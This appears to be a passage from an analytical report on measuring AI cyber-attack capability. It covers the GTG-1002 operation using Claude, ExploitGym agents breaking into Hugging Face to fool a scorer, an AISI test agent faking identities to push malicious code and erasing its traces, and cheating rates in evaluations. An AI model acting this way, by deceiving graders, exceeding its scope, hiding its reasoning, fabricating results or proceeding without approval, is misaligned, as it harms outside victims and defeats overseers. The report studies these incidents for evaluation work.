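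People chose the targets. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests, and they gave it small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote exploits, worked out which stolen credentials opened which systems, and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People decided whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to move further into a network, and what data to take. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person worked for two to ten minutes.

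Claude also made mistakes that a careful employee would not. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported obtaining credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check all its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic's account is unclear about who planned each operation. In one place, Anthropic describes Claude as the system that divided attacks into smaller tasks. If so, Claude did some of the planning and was close to the third of the four grades, where an agent makes its own plan for a given objective. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes Claude as an "execution engine" inside the group's software, which kept track of the attack and moved it from phase to phase. In that case, Claude filled in the details of a plan that the software supplied.

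Outsiders can't settle this from the report, which names no victims and includes no prompts, transcripts or code from the group's software. It also omits technical traces that other security teams could look for in their own logs, such as the network addresses the group used. Anthropic has commercial reasons to present Claude as powerful and itself as watchful, so independent confirmation would be valuable. But a company that only wanted to impress people would probably not have mentioned that Claude invented data.

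### What 80 to 90 per cent measures

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work independently. It bases this on the number, speed and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations a second. No person could enter commands that fast, but a script could, so the speed doesn't show that Claude chose them.

"Tactical work" excludes strategy by definition. Suppose the intelligence service's agent carries out 90 steps inside the fisheries ministry, while its operators make ten strategic decisions, such as going after the quota, trying the ministry first and waiting until March. If each step and each decision counts equally, the agent has done 90 per cent of the work without making any of the strategic choices. Trying another 900 passwords, all wrong, would raise its share to 99 per cent. An agent that made all ten decisions and left the 90 steps to people would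 have a share of 10 per cent.

Anthropic's example of a database theft has the same structure. It lists nine steps for Claude and two for the operator, which would put Claude's share at 82 per cent. One of the operator's two steps was to approve which data to take.

The estimate that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort is probably too low. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how the group used Claude. If an analyst had spent two months choosing the 30 targets without Claude's help, Anthropic's records would not include that work.

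Claude made some choices itself inside the networks, such as which systems looked valuable. But Anthropic says Claude kept the work on each target separate, and gives no example of a discovery at one organisation changing what Claude did at another. The group also seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer-term work. If anyone coordinated the operations towards a wider aim, the available evidence suggests it was people rather than Claude.

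### The attack on Hugging Face

No person directed the attack on Hugging Face, which is also much better documented. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did and why.

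On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program using one specified flaw, but an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some discovered they could leave messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of those 700 ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

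On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had exposed online. The next day agents used a malicious dataset to read files on the company's servers, and within hours they could run commands there. They then downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI, which calls the agents' actions unintended.

OpenAI had told each agent to use only the specified flaw. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag without it, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. They therefore decided on their own to fool the scorer, and to attack Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

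From outside, the attack looked like a search for answers, and Fortune (2026) described it that way in July. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60, and the solutions or records for about 30. An attacker with either motive would have broken into the same servers, so Hugging Face's logs alone would not have been enough to tell the two motives apart.

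The plan was poor strategy. The agents could evidently choose an intermediate goal without being asked, but they didn't need the one they chose. No scorer read transcripts in OpenAI's set-up, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out. Many joined the attack with little idea of how it would help, beyond a hope of finding something useful.

The evidence of coordination is more impressive. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of another agent working on the same task. It divided the problem into several lines of research and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those sent while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to it. Other agents later led the attack on Hugging Face. The agents developed signals for claiming shared resources and vetoing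 one another's plans, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run a risky experiment for the rest. The system sometimes failed, as when one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a plan.

The agents also changed direction when the evidence changed. After one of them showed that it could read Hugging Face's files, the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. But these many agents were coordinating within a single operation, which lasted about four days and had one main target, whereas a campaign also requires coordination among operations.

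It is less certain how much of this the agents invented. OpenAI reports that agents in training runs had left each other notes in the same store since May, and that one of them had used an exposed credential to search Hugging Face for a missing file. The research model's training overlapped with this period, so it may have learned that such methods work. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had included collaboration in some cases. The investigation did not cover the effect of training, but The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should.

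The records also have weaknesses. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could remove confidential details from the published account. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. At least 96 transcripts contained faked commands or results, because agents had been testing ways to deceive the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes, but they can't be sure they found them all.

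### AISI's July incident

Two weeks later, AISI was comparing seven models on two cyber ranges and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

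Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they shouldn't count as 19 separate pieces of evidence. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented other people to vouch for the code. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A diagram summarising the agent's reasoning, from AISI's technical report and reproduced by Willison (2026), shows that it then planned to wait a few minutes before a second false identity defended the code, so that the support would look independent. A human reviewer still rejected the code.

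The agent chose its own target and method, and adjusted its timing and tactics to the people opposing it. The Zero Energy range had no defenders who responded, so it never tested whether an agent could adjust to opponents. In this respect, the incident is better evidence than any of AISI's range results for the fourth grade, at which an agent chooses its own targets and timing. But the agent's judgement was bad. It seems to have attacked the project because it wrongly thought the project was connected to its task.

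AISI's set-up also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the information they needed. OpenAI points out that the prompt named several systems as out of bounds but didn't explain how agents could use the internet.

AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it thought the situation was fictional. This matters for judging its strategy, because an agent that thinks nobody is real has no reason to weigh the risk of getting caught.

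The table compares who made the main decisions in the three cases.

| Decision | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face | AISI's July test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original aim | People | People (OpenAI's test tasks) | People (AISI's challenge) |
| Organisation or project to attack | People | Agents | Agent |
| Route | Claude, the group's software or both | Agents | Agent |
| Approval of key steps | People | No person, though agents sometimes asked one another | No person |
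| What ended it | Anthropic banned the accounts | Many runs stopped, then Hugging Face cut off access | AISI stopped the runs |

None of the three attacks ended because an agent decided that the target was no longer worth the risk. The agent that had sent out hundreds of assignments came closest. It seemed to turn away from Hugging Face after other agents found no connection to the programs they had to exploit, but its run ended soon afterwards.

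### Capability and propensity

In both July incidents, agents did things that nobody had requested. This is evidence about both their capability and their propensity, meaning what they tend to do in a given situation. An unrequested attack shows that an agent can carry out at least the steps it completed, but the absence of one doesn't show that it can't, because the agent may be obeying the rules or may never have thought of attacking.

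A model may be able to do things that it usually won't do. AISI found no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, yet agents running on the same model had helped to attack Hugging Face earlier that month. The 34 runs therefore didn't mean that the model was incapable of taking part in such an attack. The GTG-1002 operators exploited the same difference between willingness and ability when they lied to Claude about who they were, which changed what it was willing to do without making it any more skilful.

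AISI has since studied this behaviour in a full simulation, where agents can't reach real people. Without being asked, some agents completed supply-chain attacks on targets outside their task, corrupting software that others rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent.

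These figures combine propensity with capability:

P(completes an attack) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries).

If both models succeeded in 90 per cent of their attempts, Astra must have tried in about 32 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent, so they would differ only in propensity. If both instead tried in 40 per cent of runs, Astra must have succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 16 per cent, so they would differ only in capability.

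The explanation is probably a mixture of capability and propensity. Irregular found that Astra exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, so Astra may well be better at completing an attack once it starts. The evidence on propensity is mixed. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor to take harmful, unwanted actions in browsing and office work, but an agent that behaves well in those tasks may still break the rules of a difficult hacking challenge.

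Instructions can also greatly change how often a model attacks. In the AISI test from OpenAI's system card, ruling out internet access more explicitly cut Astra's rate of attacks on outside projects by a factor of 30, with no change in the model's ability. The September gap between the two models was less than fivefold, so it could easily arise without any difference in ability.

These tests also show how an investigator could mistake an agent's decision for a person's. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security firm Socket, notes that Astra sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without getting it. If the log of a real attack were incomplete, an investigator who saw a request followed by the action could easily assume that someone had approved it.

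Testers can measure capability more directly by telling both models that they may target any project in the simulation, then comparing how often each succeeds. If GPT-5.6 Sol did as well as Astra with permission, the gap in September would have come from propensity. The success rate with permission is the better guide to a model's capability level, because a criminal would give it permission. Whoever is running the agent should care most about how often it succeeds without permission.

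## When a test result does not fix the level

An agent's tendency to break rules can also distort an ordinary capability test. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June, the model cheated so often that the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

### Cheating in cyber tests

AISI counts an action as cheating if the agent goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule to reach the goal in a way the task shouldn't allow. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, used an automated monitor to flag cheating attempts in the records of five models' cyber tests. AISI had not prompted any of the models to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model, and the rates below come from The Decoder's *Every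 frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The OpenAI models mostly attacked systems other than the target or searched the internet for solutions, while the Claude models tended to get around the restrictions of their sandbox. A set-up mistake made one test impossible. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

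With 475 runs, chance could move each rate by about three percentage points either way, so the order of the three OpenAI models is unreliable. The rates are also minimums, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability. Which model exceeds its authorised scope more often also depends on the test. In OpenAI's test of difficult and impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, but in AISI's simulated supply-chain tests Astra did so more often than Sol.

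An attempt to cheat raises a score only if it works and nobody notices. AISI's staff read transcripts from every capability evaluation it publishes, and as far as AISI knows, cheating has not raised any of the published scores. Even without that check, the attempts the monitor detected in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs could account for at most 12.6 percentage points of its score, and only if every attempt had produced a flag. That error would be modest if the attempts were spread evenly across tasks, but serious if they fell mostly on the hardest tasks, which determine the level.

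Testers have no easy substitute for reading the transcripts. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked them about it. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40 per cent of cases, and that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87 per cent.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR's tests use software tasks rather than cyber tasks, but the same problem arises. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

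| How METR treats the cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The estimates differ so much because a horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks. In a hypothetical set of ten attempts at a 16-hour task, four succeed honestly, four succeed by cheating and two fail. The success rate is 40 per cent if the cheating attempts count as failures, 67 per cent if the testers discard them and 80 per cent if they count as successes. On the curve used earlier for time horizons, with b fixed at 2/3, those rates correspond to horizons of about 9, 45 and 128 hours. A real estimate uses many tasks, but when METR discarded cheating attempts, it had no data left for several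 of its most informative long tasks.

The choice of method also changes how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a result of 11.3 hours puts it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which is separate from the cyber threshold. It based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores OpenAI supplied. This is a reasonable way to judge a model when the main test fails, but it makes the outside assessor depend partly on the developer's own results.

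### Whether a shortcut counts

Unlike in most exams, stealing the answers in a hacking test can show skill in the subject, because the subject is gaining access to things that somebody tried to protect. Real attackers ignore rules, so one could argue that every shortcut that works should count.

A task's level is based on the intended way of solving it, and an agent may get the flag another way. If an expert task asks an agent to break an encryption scheme, but a careless tester has left the flag in an open file, the agent can simply read the file, as a non-expert could. Another agent might get the flag by breaking out of its sandbox, which may be harder than the intended task. Both agents would get the same score, though neither would have shown that it can break the encryption.

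An assessor should grade what the agent did and ask whether the same method could work on a real target. A hospital has no scoring software to attack and no published solution, so success by those means is poor evidence that an agent could break into one. But a hospital may well have a misconfigured router like the one the agents found on Zero Energy, and a real intruder could have taken the same shortcut. The assessor should record a sandbox escape separately, because it is both evidence of skill and a warning about how the model behaves.

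Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a test that avoids much of this difficulty by letting the agent choose its own route. Irregular fixes the objective and the starting position, then bases its assessment on the exploit path and techniques the agent used. It also sets up markers that reveal partial success. For example, it installs an app with a distinctive name on a phone and asks an agent to attack the phone through its browser. A browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed, so if the name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches the objective.

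### Scores that rise with the budget

An agent that fails a task at one budget may solve it at a larger one. In tests for AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual, with AISI allowing 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million, so an assessor who stopped at 10 million would have thought them beyond the models' ability.

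Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

s(B) = s(B₀) + k × log₂(B/B₀)

Here, s is the success rate, B is the budget, B₀ is the budget at which the comparison starts, and k is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that might score 5 per cent with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so k is about 5.4 percentage points. If the pattern continued, the model would need about 660 million tokens to reach 50 per cent. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because no score can pass 100 per cent. But AISI notes that a change from 5 to 30 per cent could already take a model over a risk threshold.

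An attacker could easily afford the larger budget. AISI's attempts with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

Low token limits reduce scores most on the long tasks that separate the higher levels. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens a task needs is proportional to the time a skilled person takes, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

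The token budget also changes the time horizon. AISI estimates the best models' 80 per cent horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is an extrapolation, since AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend is also about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget, so the horizon doubles in about five-eighths of the time.

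McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined ten models' results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts at each. They credit an attempt from the moment it first succeeds, so a model's curve can rise or stay level as the budget grows but can't fall. The score at one budget is therefore a lower bound on the score at any larger one. To see whether a model was still improving when the test ended, they measure the slope over the last doubling:

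g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where y is the score in per cent and cap is the largest budget. A model that goes from 60 per cent at 25 million tokens to 63 per cent at 50 million is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if it is below 1 point. All ten models were above that at 50 million tokens, so the test had not found the limit of any of them.

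A failure is more informative when the agent has stopped making progress as it uses more tokens. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress within its budget of 100 million tokens, probably because the remaining steps were beyond it. A different scaffold might still have helped, but more tokens alone probably wouldn't have.

A lower bound on a test score may not be a lower bound on success in a real attack, because the agents in these tests learned at once whether they had succeeded, and nobody shut them out for failing.

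### Other causes of a low score

A weak scaffold can waste a large token budget. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task needs a way to keep what it has learned. In the main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, the scaffold had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. Without something similar, an agent with millions of tokens left may keep repeating an approach that has already failed. AISI acknowledges that its time-horizon estimates understate what models can do because they rely on a simple scaffold.

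Refusals also lower scores. A test of Astra's public version would mostly measure its safeguards, so OpenAI ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym with the production safeguards off. Astra solved 42.4 per cent of ExploitGym, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 30.3 per cent. A model that recognised it was being tested could also do badly on purpose, and a larger budget wouldn't reveal its full ability.

### Whether the levels are cumulative

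Even a valid score at a generous budget identifies a level only if the levels are cumulative, as described in the original maturity model. Statisticians call a perfectly cumulative scale a Guttman scale. The table shows three hypothetical agents.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| C | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

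Agents A and B fit the scale, so anyone who hears that B passed three levels knows which three. Agent C doesn't fit. Calling it a Hard-level agent hides its failure at Easy, and calling it a two-level agent suggests that it passed Easy and failed Hard. Four levels allow 16 patterns of passes and failures, but only five fit a Guttman scale.

Irregular defines a model's capability as "the highest difficulty level it can reach", which relies on the cumulative claim. Its own results fit that claim poorly, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Astra solved 39 per cent of the Hard challenges and 30 per cent of the Medium ones.

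This evidence is weaker than it looks. The published percentages and totals would fit, for example, 43 Easy, 110 Medium and 66 Hard challenges. With those numbers, if Medium and Hard were equally difficult for Astra, a lead this big for Hard would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The difficulty ratings may also be wrong. Irregular predicts them before any model runs, then checks them against the models' results. If it lowers a challenge's rating because models solved it, the levels will look more cumulative whether or not the skills build on one another.

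Comparisons between models avoid this problem because they need no difficulty ratings. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the collection. If one model can do task X but not Y, and another can do Y but not X, the two tasks can't form a Guttman scale, in which any model that can do the harder task can also do the easier one. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, and AISI has not yet published the details, but wrong difficulty ratings can't easily explain them.

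Skills also improve at different speeds. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, average success on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios more than doubled, while success at evasion barely changed. Evasion had plenty of room to improve, so a single underlying ability can't easily explain both results. However, the evasion score comes from only part of a set of 22 short challenges, so it could have missed a small improvement. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes another common split, in which a model does well on separate tasks but fails when it has to put them in sequence or recover from its own errors.

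### A score for each ability

If an agent has no single level, assessors can give it a profile with a separate score for each ability. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a method that could support such a profile. For each step in a test scenario, the method separately rates the difficulty of finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, gathering intelligence, staying hidden and deceiving people. It rates planning once for the whole scenario. The ratings normally run from 0 to 10, based on the skill a person would need. The steps an agent completes show which abilities it has demonstrated, and at what difficulty.

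Irregular also calculates a total for the scenario, and its formula shows how much a total can hide. It combines n scores, c₁ to cₙ, as

ln(e^c₁ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1)),

first within each step and then across the steps. The highest score dominates. For example, a step with 3.0 for writing exploits and 1.9 for staying hidden comes to 3.2. Irregular then divides the planning score by five and adds it, so planning contributes at most two points.

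An operation might have ten easy steps, each scoring 1, and planning that scores the full 10. The steps combine to 2.9 and planning adds two points, the most it can, for a total of 4.9, which Irregular would class as Medium. The two-point cap on planning is Irregular's best current estimate, and it may suit the scenarios Irregular has scored. But it would badly understate the difficulty of a campaign in which every break-in was easy and choosing the targets was hard. Irregular calls the total "coarse by design" and publishes the step scores beside it.

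One limit of profiles is that there is no natural place to stop dividing capabilities. Irregular divides its six into 21 smaller ones and concedes that a model may be uneven even within one of those. Another limit is that each extra score needs enough tasks to be reliable.

A developer with a profile of six scores still has to decide whether to add a safeguard, and any rule for turning the scores into a yes or a no creates a cut-off. The right rule depends on the decision. An agent that scores 9 for exploits and 4 for staying hidden will probably get caught if it works alone on a monitored network, but a team of skilled intruders could do the hiding themselves and use the agent for its exploits. A developer choosing safeguards should therefore pay most attention to the agent's strongest ability, while someone asking whether it could run an intrusion alone should look at the weakest ability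 the intrusion requires.

Levels are worth keeping for such decisions, provided that whoever assigns them also publishes the profile, the budget and the rule.

### GPT-6 Astra on each scale

OpenAI itself rated Astra Critical, while the other grades in the table are inferences from published test results. The Critical rating applies to the model with "the appropriate tools and access", according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), so it describes an equipped agent rather than the model alone.

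| Scale | Grade | Main evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (Mayoral-Vilches, Levels 0 to 5) | 3, perhaps 4 | Completed Zero Energy without human help | Whether it can also repair flaws and handle unusual cases alone |
| Skill (AISI's four levels) | Probably expert at writing exploits | 100% on Irregular's short exploitation challenges | AISI success rates by level: not found |
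| Time horizon (METR, AISI) | No grade | None | An estimate for Astra: not found |
| Human attack groups (RAND, OC1 to OC5) | No overall grade, but some skills typical of OC3 or above | Found and exploited zero-days in well-protected products | A RAND rating: not found. Operations that stay hidden for months |
| Risk threshold (OpenAI) | Critical | Broke a widely used browser and a hardened operating system | New strategies against organisations that respond |
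| Decisions made by the agent (grades 1 to 4) | 3 | Found its own route through Zero Energy | Results on similar networks, and a choice among real targets |
| Profile (Irregular's tests) | Uneven | Exploitation 100%, simulated network attacks 100%, multi-stage scenarios 59%, evasion 52% | Separate scores for deceiving people and gathering intelligence: not found |

More runs of the same tests would fill few of these gaps. Measuring a time horizon for Astra would probably require tasks much longer than 12 hours, since weaker models already complete AISI's longest ones. RAND thinks useful assessments of evasion and strategy will probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Testers would then have to report the quality of the defenders along with the token budget and the scaffold.
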